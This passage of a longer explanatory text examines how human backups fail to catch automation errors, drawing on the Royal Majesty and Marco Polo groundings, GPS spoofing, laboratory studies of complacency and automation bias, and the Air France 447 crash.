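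The Loran-C receiver was in the chart room too. The chief officer testified that he had compared its position with the GPS position at 5 and 6 p.m. on June 10 and found them about a mile apart. By then the actual gap between them must have been around 14 miles, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

At 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar echo about seven miles away. It appeared when and where he expected the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and it matched the buoy's position on the radar map. It was probably the AR buoy, which marks a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of the BA buoy. He could not tell the two apart on radar. Their lights flash in different patterns, but glare from the setting sun hid the buoy as the ship passed it. When the captain asked about the buoy, the chief officer said that he had detected it on radar,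 but not that he hadn't seen it. Taking the echo for the BA buoy was the most excusable of the errors, because the radar, which was independent of GPS, seemed by coincidence to confirm the displayed position.

The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., had much better evidence that something was wrong. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the shipping lanes. He never saw the next buoy, BB, but told the captain that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A few minutes after the captain left the bridge at about 10:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again did nothing. At 10:20 the ship veered suddenly. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar at a longer range and saw Nantucket less than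 ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

A shallow-water alarm could have warned the officers up to 40 minutes earlier. They normally set it to sound at three metres under the keel, but on this voyage it was still at zero, the setting for harbours.

Ignoring the lights was a clear case of automation bias, while neglecting the Loran-C receiver was closer to complacency. The NTSB thought that the system's good record since the ship entered service three years earlier may have persuaded the officers that a second source was unnecessary. This fits experimental findings about people who monitor reliable machines. STN Atlas had also warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

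The ship had several people to back up the automation, but they didn't make a failure much less likely to go unnoticed, because the three watch officers and the captain all relied on the same display. The lookouts didn't rely on it, but they could only report to an officer who trusted it.

### Damage, findings and recommendations

Nobody was hurt and no oil leaked. Five tugs pulled the ship free almost a day later. Repairs cost about $2 million, and the company lost about $5 million in revenue while the ship was out of service. Two ferries had come to take the passengers off, but the sea became too rough for the transfer. If the shoal had opened the hull, more than 1,500 people would have been stuck on a leaking ship in worsening weather.

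The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them to use it, the poor design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs that the ship was off course. It said the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". It concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if its automation had suited the people using it.

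Most of the accident report's recommendations follow from the sequence of failures. Raytheon should make alarms that continue until somebody silences them. STN Atlas should build systems that compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew to changes in the receivers' accuracy or mode. The standards bodies should create an explicit code for dead reckoning. Majesty Cruise Line, which owned the ship, should formally train its officers and have them use landmarks, depth soundings and more than one source of position.

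The board also wanted every such system to undergo a *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers suppose that each part in turn has failed and trace what the rest of the system would do. Aircraft and spacecraft designers already did this routinely. The method suits tail failures because engineers don't have to wait for one to happen. Nobody had noticed the flaw in three years of successful voyages, but an engineer who unplugged the antenna at sea would have seen the console carry on as before.

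### The ferry Marco Polo

On October 22, 2023, the ferry *Marco Polo* had a very similar accident off southern Sweden. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) traces it to an outdated GPS receiver. At 2 a.m. local time, midnight by the receiver's clock, the receiver's date jumped back to March 2004. The electronic chart and one of the two radars rejected the receiver's signal and switched to dead reckoning.

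The equipment, unlike the *Royal Majesty*'s, detected the loss of signal and sounded repeated alarms for about ten minutes. The crew acknowledged them all, but the failure came during a change of watch. The departing officer knew the receiver had lost its signal and assumed his replacement knew too. The replacement thought the problem affected only the other radar. Once the crew had acknowledged the alarms, the chart looked normal apart from small markings in a sidebar.

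The ferry had a second GPS receiver, which worked all night. It supplied the transmitter that broadcasts the ship's position, so people ashore could see the correct track while the officers looked at a false one. A selector switch on the bridge would have connected the second receiver to the chart.

The ferry passed on the wrong side of an island and slid over a shoal at 5:13 a.m. The crew felt about 20 seconds of strong vibration, saw that the chart showed deep water, and carried on. Eleven minutes later the ferry ran aground and stuck. An hour after that, a rescue coordinator told the captain by telephone that the ship seemed to be on a shoal, and the captain replied that the chart showed 30 metres of water. Between 49 and 81 cubic metres of heavy fuel oil leaked out, by one estimate, and damaged nature reserves along the coast.

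An alarm that continues until somebody silences it, as the NTSB had recommended to Raytheon, is only a partial remedy, because the crew can silence it and then forget it. A display that still looked plainly different an hour later, or an automatic comparison with the second receiver, would have given the officers more chances to notice. The fault was also a common-cause failure, since several other ships with the same receiver and software had the same problem.

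### False signals from outside

The loose cable affected one ship, but interference with satellite signals can mislead every ship and aircraft in a region, and it has become common. *Jamming* overwhelms the signals with radio noise, so receivers lose their position. *Spoofing* replaces the signals with fake ones, so receivers keep reporting positions that are false.

Satellite signals are faint when they reach the ground, and civilian ones generally carry no proof of their origin, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with its own. In the simplest case, one antenna transmits imitations of several satellites' signals at once. The imitations all reach a more distant ship later by the same amount, and its receiver treats this shared delay as an error in its own clock. Receivers many miles apart can therefore calculate the same false position. Ships also broadcast their GPS positions to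 one another through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so an officer may see other vessels in the wrong places as well.

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched recorded AIS broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for positions on land, speeds above 60 knots, and jumps of more than 5 km from the position predicted from a ship's previous movement. To rule out faulty equipment on single ships, they kept only areas where many vessels showed such errors together. They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

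The method would miss a fault like the *Royal Majesty*'s, because a false position that moves at 14 knots in a plausible direction, with an error that grows by half a mile an hour, passes all three tests. So the study measures crude interference on a large scale but can't show how much subtle spoofing there is.

One of the hotspots was in the Red Sea near Sudan, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground on May 10, 2025, while sailing from Sudan to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. The day before, according to India Seatrade News, the UK Maritime Trade Operations office had said that several vessels were reporting GPS interference there for hours at a time. The same article cites the maritime data firm Windward, which counted more than 180 affected vessels in the Red Sea area in the first quarter of the year. The *Antonia* was stuck for more than five weeks, and Raymaker and colleagues put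 the cost at several million dollars.

Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reported that a ship-tracking company blamed the grounding on fake signals that gave the crew inaccurate positions. There is good evidence that the ship was spoofed but weaker evidence of why it grounded, because AIS data show what a ship transmitted, not what its officers saw or did. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) notes that the data once placed the ship about 80 km inland. No officer would believe that, so the crew may well have known that GPS was useless and failed to navigate safely without it. That would call for different training than if they had trusted a believable false track.

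GPS interference also happens far from war zones. Late on January 29, 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages within an hour, and aircraft over the nearby Channel Islands had similar trouble. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) shows the track of a container ship whose reported speed briefly passed 100 knots. The Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause. The night was clear, the worst position jumps lasted only minutes, and all the ships reached port safely.

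Jamming is easier to notice, so it more often causes delays than wrecks. The survey company Fugro was still losing work in the Gulf in October 2026 because its vessels couldn't navigate accurately enough, according to MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026). Fugro has begun fitting antennas and software that filter out the jamming.

Cross-checking still works against false signals, but the second source has to be independent of satellites. The spare GPS receiver that could have saved the *Marco Polo* would be little help against a spoofer, because both receivers would pick up the same counterfeit signal. Radar ranges to a headland, depth soundings and a look out of the window don't depend on GPS, but they are of little use in mid-ocean. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports that the British government wants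 the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran, which works farther from shore, as an input to ships' electronic navigation. eLoran is a successor to the Loran-C system that the *Royal Majesty* carried. The foundation, whose president is the Goward of the California article, campaigns for backups to GPS and so has an interest in the outcome, but an eLoran receiver would give an autopilot the kind of comparison that the *Royal Majesty*'s lacked.

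## Experiments on how people watch reliable machines

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers stopped checking equipment that had worked reliably for three years. A single accident can't show how much of their inattention came from that reliability and how much from poor training or a confusing display. Psychologists can separate these causes in a laboratory by giving similar people the same task with different machines. They mostly use simulated cockpits and control rooms, and they introduce the failures themselves, so they know how many people could have caught.

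### Four gauges and two other jobs

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the best-known of these studies, which tested 40 people in two experiments. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the first experiment in a technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. In the first experiment, 24 adults did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation, over four 30-minute sessions. They always manually kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. They were also responsible for four temperature and pressure gauges, which software monitored.

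Normally each pointer wavered around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a pointer moved off centre to indicate a malfunction. If the software detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected it in four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the pointer and press the right key. If the person missed it too, the fault cleared itself after ten seconds.

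The researchers told participants that the software would miss some malfunctions, that they had to deal with those themselves, and that they should concentrate on the tracking and the fuel. For some participants, the software always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period (87.5%) and left two for the person. For others, it always caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

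In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ reliably. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people whose software kept changing in reliability. The average detection rates were 33% with constant reliability and 82% with alternating reliability, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The people who had been watching software with constant reliability improved, but they never did as well as the other group.

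When reliability stayed constant, its level made no detectable difference to how closely people watched. People whose software missed seven faults every ten minutes were no more watchful than people whose software missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a view of a device early on and stop revising it if the device behaves consistently, but keep revising it if the device's behavior keeps changing. This may be right, but with 24 people split into four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the reliability level.

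In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do.

This helps explain why an earlier experiment found no complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours with no other task. Some had a computer aid that pointed out aircraft on conflicting paths. The aid failed once early and once late, and the people who had it caught those conflicts about as well as the people without it. Drivers supervising automation are also supposed to have only one task, though they may add others. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior, and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the evidence on how often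 they look away from the road as mixed.

### When failures are rarer

Even the better software in the gauge experiment failed every five minutes, too often for use in an aircraft. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a more realistic rate, with only one failure in a half-hour session. People doing several tasks were more likely to miss the failure when software monitored the gauges than when they monitored the gauges themselves. They were also more likely to miss it near the end of the session than near the start.

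Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested even more reliable machines and found that people got worse at catching failures as reliability rose. This seems to contradict the gauge experiment, where the level of reliability made no difference. The results probably differ because people can easily see that software is unreliable whether it fails two or seven times in ten minutes, whereas they may use a very reliable machine for a whole session without seeing it fail.

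Very rare failures are hard to study in a laboratory. If a machine fails once in 10,000 hours, researchers would need about 500,000 one-hour sessions to see 50 natural failures. They can cause failures deliberately instead, but a participant who has caught one knows that more may come. Each participant therefore provides only one observation that isn't affected by an earlier failure, and studies of first failures tend to be small.

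### Missed events and wrong advice

Watching gauges measures complacency. To measure automation bias, researchers need a machine that gives advice and other instruments that contradict it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, ran such a test in a basic flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 students volunteered and half of them flew with an automated aid. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems, announced events and recommended responses. It was very reliable but not perfect. Both groups also had ordinary instruments, which were always right.

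When the aid failed to announce an event, its users missed the event 41% of the time, while people without an aid missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, people followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed the error.

The aid also helped people do modestly better on the events it handled correctly, according to *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on this research. If people with the aid catch every event it announces, they miss only 41% of the events it leaves out, while unaided people miss 3% of all events. The aid then reduces missed events overall if it leaves out fewer than 3/41 of events, or about 7%. An aid that leaves out one event in 100 would cut missed events from 3% to about 0.4%, before counting the harm from its wrong recommendations.

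### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that about half of the people who followed bad advice from an automated aid had checked it first.

The participants were engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm sounded, and they had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. Most of the readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and then showed for ten seconds, so the computer could record which ones each person had looked at.

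In the first experiment, 14 students worked by hand, and three groups of 14 had an automated aid. One version of the aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the steps to take, and the most automated version carried out those steps once the student agreed. The researchers warned all the aided students to check each diagnosis before starting a repair. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one.

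Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted its wrong diagnosis, and only one of the 14 working by hand got that fault wrong. The computer's records show that 11 of the 18 had opened every reading needed to see the error. They had spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down as soon as the readings stopped fitting the diagnosis.

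These 11 students might have noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway. To find out, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students, stopping the simulation right after each one accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the student had seen. Eleven of the 88 had accepted it, five of them after checking everything. Only one of those five could report the contradictory readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the flow on the screen had been much too low.

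The numbers are small, but they suggest a failure that would not show up in a log of completed checks. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about operators' written logs.

### Why experts and warnings don't fix it

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes both complacency and most automation bias to where people put their attention. A person with several tasks has to neglect something, and a machine that has been working well looks like the safest thing to neglect. When nothing goes wrong, the person gets no sign that this was a mistake and neglects the machine a little more. Some people check it less often, while others, such as the students who saw a normal nitrogen flow, keep checking but with little attention.

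According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. We would expect this if the cause is attention, because training gives people more knowledge but doesn't let them watch more things at once, and experts have usually seen the machine work properly many more times. Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation didn't announce.

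In a more recent experiment in medicine, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists' share of correct grades fell from 82% to 46%. Among the least experienced, it fell from about 80% to 20%.

Warnings have little effect for a similar reason. Before the gauge and life-support experiments began, the researchers told all the participants that the automation could fail, but for the next hour or two the machine's behaviour suggested otherwise. A reminder to check also can't help someone who already opens every reading but doesn't take it in.

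### Is it sensible to check less?

The people in these experiments may have been doing nothing wrong, since checking takes effort and it makes sense to check a machine less often when it rarely fails. Moray and Inagaki (2000) made this objection to the research on complacency. They argued that a missed failure doesn't prove that someone checked too little, because even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere.

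In the gauge experiment, each fault was visible for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds, and recognized any fault at once, would catch about a third of them, the same share that the people with constant software caught. To catch 82%, they would have had to look about every 12 seconds. Glancing every 30 seconds while doing two other jobs seems fairly diligent, even though it misses about 67% of the faults.

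How much checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. A check pays for itself if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the machine is wrong this time, q is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the loss that catching the error would avoid, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a navigation app gives a bad route once in 1,000 trips, a careful look at the map would reveal nine out of ten bad routes, and the look takes one minute. It is then worth taking only if a bad route costs more than about 1,100 minutes, or 18 hours. Almost all bad routes cost far less, so a driver who never looks is behaving sensibly, with a miss rate of 100%. A route over a collapsed bridge costs incomparably more. If the app gets ten times better, the threshold rises to 185 hours, so a rational user of a better machine should check it less.

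The experiments support part of this objection. In the life-support simulation, students found a good way to save effort. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while they kept opening about 93% of the essential ones.

Other results don't fit the idea that people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort. People looked at the gauges no more often when the software failed seven times in ten minutes than when it failed twice, though someone making that trade-off would have looked more. The people with alternating software caught far more failures, yet their tracking and fuel management were not detectably worse, so the extra vigilance seems to have interfered little with their other tasks. And the students who opened every reading without taking it in made the effort to check but gained nothing from it.

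However, the gauge experiment is weaker evidence of irrationality than it looks. A missed fault disappeared after ten seconds without consequences, and the instructions had put the other two jobs first. Participants might have looked more often if a miss had cost them money, but we can't tell from this experiment how much more often.

In real use, people also can't learn p or L from their own experience. A driver who has followed 2,000 good routes knows that bad ones are rare, but not how bad the worst would be. Checking rarely is therefore often reasonable given what a person has seen, but it still lets rare, severe failures through. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), writing about computer support in health care, argue that the word "over-reliance" suggests a misunderstanding of what causes these errors and leads organizations to choose training or new procedures, which address only some of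 the causes. If users skip checks because the checks are slow and almost never find anything, making them quicker will help more than training or new procedures.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

An aid can do more or less of a job, from displaying information to diagnosing a problem, recommending an action or carrying the action out. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments is the basis for the prediction that the more of the job the automation was doing, the worse people cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues have defended the meta-analysis against its critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

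For each experiment, the analysts ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with people's performance scores. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
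| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while it worked and worsened it when it failed. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than the evidence for the harm, and the last two results are close to what chance could produce. The analysts also counted only whether each experiment had found a statistically significant difference, not how large it was, so their result gives the direction of the effect but not a usable miss rate.

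The trade-off was sharpest where the automation went from describing a situation to choosing the response. Across that boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, though it came from at most six experiments. In one of them, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots who encountered ice in a simulated flight. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also told them what to do. Both aids helped when they were correct, but pilots given wrong information did worse than with no aid, especially when the aid also gave instructions.

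In the life-support experiment, however, students accepted the wrong diagnosis at similar rates whether the aid only diagnosed (43%), also listed the steps (50%) or carried them out (36%). When they later had to keep the oxygen level steady by hand, those who had used the most automated version had not improved with practice as the others had. More automation may therefore do more to weaken the skill of taking over than to reduce the chance of noticing a failure.

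Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that results from such experiments apply to professionals, because the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. They tested eight crews of licensed nuclear operators in a simulator. Each crew worked through a power plant's test procedures by hand and with software that automated the work to three different degrees. With more automation, the crews were no worse at dealing with a failure and were more aware of the situation.

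Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant, while the procedure software went on working. Software that helps with faults would naturally not make people worse at handling them.
- The measure of awareness asked which readings were important, not what they currently showed.
- The operators' own ratings of how far the automation left them out of the loop did follow the prediction.
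- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off.

The objection about sample size seems the strongest. A null result from eight crews can't rule out a substantial effect, and after the first stuck valve the crews had good reason to expect another. The objection about the valve is less convincing, because automation in the field often fails with every part working when it meets a problem it was not built for, as when a car doesn't recognize an overturned lorry.

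In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so adding detail to a simplified task doesn't make its results apply to them. They may be right, but evidence from other professionals is scarce and ambiguous. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they did somewhat worse than without it, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces. An experiment with 50 crews, in which the automation sometimes gave wrong instructions, would do much to settle it.

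### Remedies that researchers have tested

In the gauge experiment, a person and software of alternating reliability together caught more faults than a person and software of constant reliability, even counting the alternating software's extra failures. This suggests varying a machine's reliability as a remedy, though no airline would buy equipment that becomes less reliable every ten minutes.

A more practical version is to hand the task back to the person from time to time, as Bainbridge proposed. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested this in another experiment. People worked by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten, then by hand again. They did better at their remaining tasks while the automation was on, at least until practice removed the benefit, and they showed no lasting loss when they took the task back. But they were still poor at supervising. When asked afterwards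 about small irregularities in the automation, they reported noticing between 25% and 50% of them, depending on the task.

The best-supported remedy is to let people experience a failure. In the second life-support experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, two of these 44 students (4.5%) accepted it, compared with nine (20.4%) of those who had never seen the aid fail. With so few students, the true rate after an early failure could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 15%. An earlier study from the same laboratory also found that failures during training made people check more.

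The students took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust in the aid after that single failure, but they kept checking 97% of the essential readings for the whole session. They stayed careful for longer than the people supervising AI coding agents in *Looks Fine to Me*. This may be because the students had a short, known list of readings to open, which made careful checking easy to keep up, while checking code has no obvious end. Both experiments lasted only hours, and a pilot or driver may have to remember the lesson for years.

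One way around this is to repeat the lesson during real work. Airport X-ray machines add fake weapons to the images of passengers' luggage, which keeps screeners looking and lets their employer measure how many they miss. A shipping company could do something similar by having an instructor disconnect the GPS antenna in open water and timing how long the officers take to notice. Causing a failure deliberately on a motorway could lead to a crash, so drivers would have to experience failures in a simulator.

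A machine can also display its confidence. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave some pilots a running display of an icing aid's confidence and told others only its overall reliability. The pilots with the display stalled less often and were more willing to change their response when the aid's first recommendation was wrong. Such a display helps people see when to check the machine, so they don't have to check everything. But it works only if the machine's confidence falls when the machine is wrong, so it would not have helped with the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot.

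### What the measured miss rates imply

These experiments provide measured miss rates for the formula in which the harm rate is the automation's failure rate times the miss rate. The table applies each measured rate to an aid that fails once in 1,000 trips, or ten times in 10,000.

| Experiment | Condition | Miss rate | Harmful failures in 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Constant reliability | 67% | 6.7 |
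| Parasuraman and colleagues | Alternating reliability | 18% | 1.8 |
| Skitka and colleagues | Aid fails to announce an event | 41% | 4.1 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | First wrong diagnosis | 43% | 4.3 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | First wrong diagnosis | 20% | 2.0 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Wrong diagnosis after an earlier one | 4.5% | 0.5 |

If an aid fails 100 times and its wary user misses 5% of the failures, it does harm five times. A better aid might fail only 10 times in the same use. If its user misses 43% of those failures, it does harm 4.3 times on average, so inattention cancels nearly all of the tenfold improvement. At a miss rate of 67%, the better aid is the more dangerous one. At 4.5%, almost all of the improvement remains, which is why an early failure in training may prevent more harm than a good deal of engineering.

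In the life-support experiment, students who used the automated aid still made fewer wrong repairs than those who worked by hand. The aid was wrong in one of 19 diagnoses, and 43% of the students accepted the wrong one, so about 2% of their first repairs were wrong, compared with about 9% for the students working by hand. This comparison treats all wrong repairs as equally serious. Working by hand could be safer if the faults that the aid gets wrong are also the ones that can empty the oxygen tank.

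Miss rates in real use could be higher or lower than these. Someone whose own life is at stake probably watches more carefully than a student earning €70, but the student has had only a few hours to get used to the machine. The participants had also practised the manual task shortly beforehand, so they generally knew what to do once they noticed a failure.

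## Air France 447 and the loss of manual skill

A human backup has to do more than notice a failure. On June 1, 2009, the pilots of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, knew at once that their autopilot had disconnected, but they still lost control of the aircraft. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard. The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority.

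### Three probes in one cloud

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. The faster the aircraft flies, the more the pressure in the tube exceeds the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three heated probes, each with its own computer. The flight controls normally use the middle of the three readings. They reject a reading that differs too much from the others and average the remaining two, and if those two also disagree, they reject all three.

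This works well when one probe fails. But flight 447 was flying through cloud that probably contained many ice crystals. Crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, but they can collect inside the tube faster than the heater melts them. In an example from the BEA, a blocked probe causes the airspeed indicator to show 97 knots when the aircraft is flying at 272. The three probes were identical and in the same cloud, so ice could block them all at once (a common-cause failure), and the spares gave little protection. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

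When the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and the automatic thrust control followed. The flight computers also switched to a different *control law*, the set of rules that turns movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the control surfaces. In a *stall*, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Under the normal law, the computers limit that angle, so an A330 can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Under the "alternate" law, the pilots lost this protection and had only a stall warning, just as they had to start flying by hand.

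### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had left the cockpit for a routine rest about eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot at the controls was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, while the other co-pilot had 4,479.

The aircraft began to roll right. The pilot flying made large sideways movements of the stick to correct the roll and also pulled the stick back. The nose rose from about 2.5 degrees to 11, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. In thin air near its ceiling, it could climb that fast only by losing speed.

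| Time after disconnection | Altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 35,000 feet | The autopilot disconnects |
| 0:11 | Climbing | A co-pilot announces that they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | About 37,000 feet | The left-hand speed display recovers, at 223 knots |
| 0:46 | Still climbing | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 1:00 | Near the peak of 38,000 feet | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots |
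| 1:37 | About 35,000 feet and falling | The captain returns, and the stall warning soon stops |
| 4:23 | Sea level | Impact, at a descent rate of 10,900 feet a minute (200 km/h) |

The original fault lasted only about a minute. For most of the fall, the engines worked normally, the controls responded and the probes were probably clear. The pilots needed to push the stick firmly forward to lower the nose, but none of them did so for long enough.

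The BEA thought the first pull on the stick was fairly easy to understand. The pilot was startled and in turbulence, and the blocked probes had made his displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, so he may have been trying to regain height he had never lost. It found it harder to explain why he kept pulling. He may have feared flying too fast, since a message on the screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. His training had also taught him that shaking could mean excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The *flight director*, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, vanished and came back several times, and the bars were indicating a climb when the stall warning started.

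The other co-pilot saw that they were climbing and told him to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough, and his colleague went back to working out what had failed. On an Airbus each pilot has a separate small sidestick, so neither can easily see the other's inputs.

None of the crew mentioned the stall warning, although it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning began. The BEA cites research in which people under a heavy visual workload disregard even critical alarms.

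The stall warning then became misleading. Its sensors need a good airflow, so to prevent false alarms the designers had made it switch off whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. As the aircraft fell almost flat, with its wings at more than 40 degrees to the airflow, the measured speeds dropped below that limit and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by wrongly raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

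### Taking over without knowing what is wrong

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* never learned that their equipment had failed. The pilots of flight 447 had to take control within seconds, work out what had happened and fly in conditions they had hardly practised. The miss rate covers both kinds of accident, because a backup can miss a failure in two ways:

miss rate = 1 − (chance of noticing × chance of recovering after noticing)

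A loud alarm raises the chance that a crew notices a failure to nearly 100%, but it does little to improve their chance of recovering from it. If a crew notices every failure and recovers from 95% of them, the miss rate is still 5%.

The A330's autopilot failed obviously, as Bainbridge recommended automation should, but the displays did not show the crew why. Several computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but each reported only the effects on its own functions, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The messages replaced one another quickly, and none identified the cause or the right procedure. That procedure was to switch off the automatic aids and use a table to set the nose angle and thrust that would keep the aircraft level without a speed reading.

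The BEA compared flight 447 with 17 similar losses of airspeed. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse, rarely called for the relevant procedure, and in many cases thought the stall warning was wrong, but they all survived. Counting flight 447, one crew in 18 failed to recover, though the true share is probably lower because crews don't report every event. The comparison suggests that the long pull on the stick was unusual, even though much of the crew's confusion was normal.

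The manufacturer, the airline and the regulators knew that ice could block the probes, and they counted on the procedure to contain the danger. No aircraft had strayed far from its path in earlier events, so they didn't realize that crews were not using the procedure. Air France began fitting its aircraft with a newer model of probe on May 30, two days before the crash.

The BEA concluded that the safety model had a single point of failure because it depended on pilots to steady the aircraft before they diagnosed the fault. When surprise disrupted the pilots' flying, it also made diagnosis impossible.

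### A skill they had hardly practised

Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed, or for flying by hand, at high altitude. They had practised stalls in the simulator at around 10,000 feet, knowing the stall was coming. The margin before the stall warning is wider at that altitude than in cruise, where the A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the warning.

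Normal flying didn't fill this gap. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes during each, his manual flying came to less than three hours, under 1% of the total, all at low altitude. Pilots can't easily practise at cruising altitude on passenger flights, because aircraft in most of that airspace may be separated vertically by only 1,000 feet and the rules call for an autopilot to hold the altitude.

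Flight 447 is only a partial example of Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they don't use, because these pilots had barely learned to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. The drills they had practised may even have hurt them. The pilot flying selected full thrust and a steep nose-up angle, which resembles the stall-warning drill for take-off.

### Do skills fade when a machine does the work?

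The most direct evidence on pilots' manual skills is somewhat reassuring. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument.

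That pattern fits the confused diagnosis on flight 447 better than it fits the rough handling. But the researchers didn't measure the same pilots before they began using automation, so the study can't show how much skill anyone had lost. It also included only sixteen pilots, who knew they were being tested. A pilot who flies a smooth approach in a simulator may still pull too hard on the controls when an alarm goes off at night.

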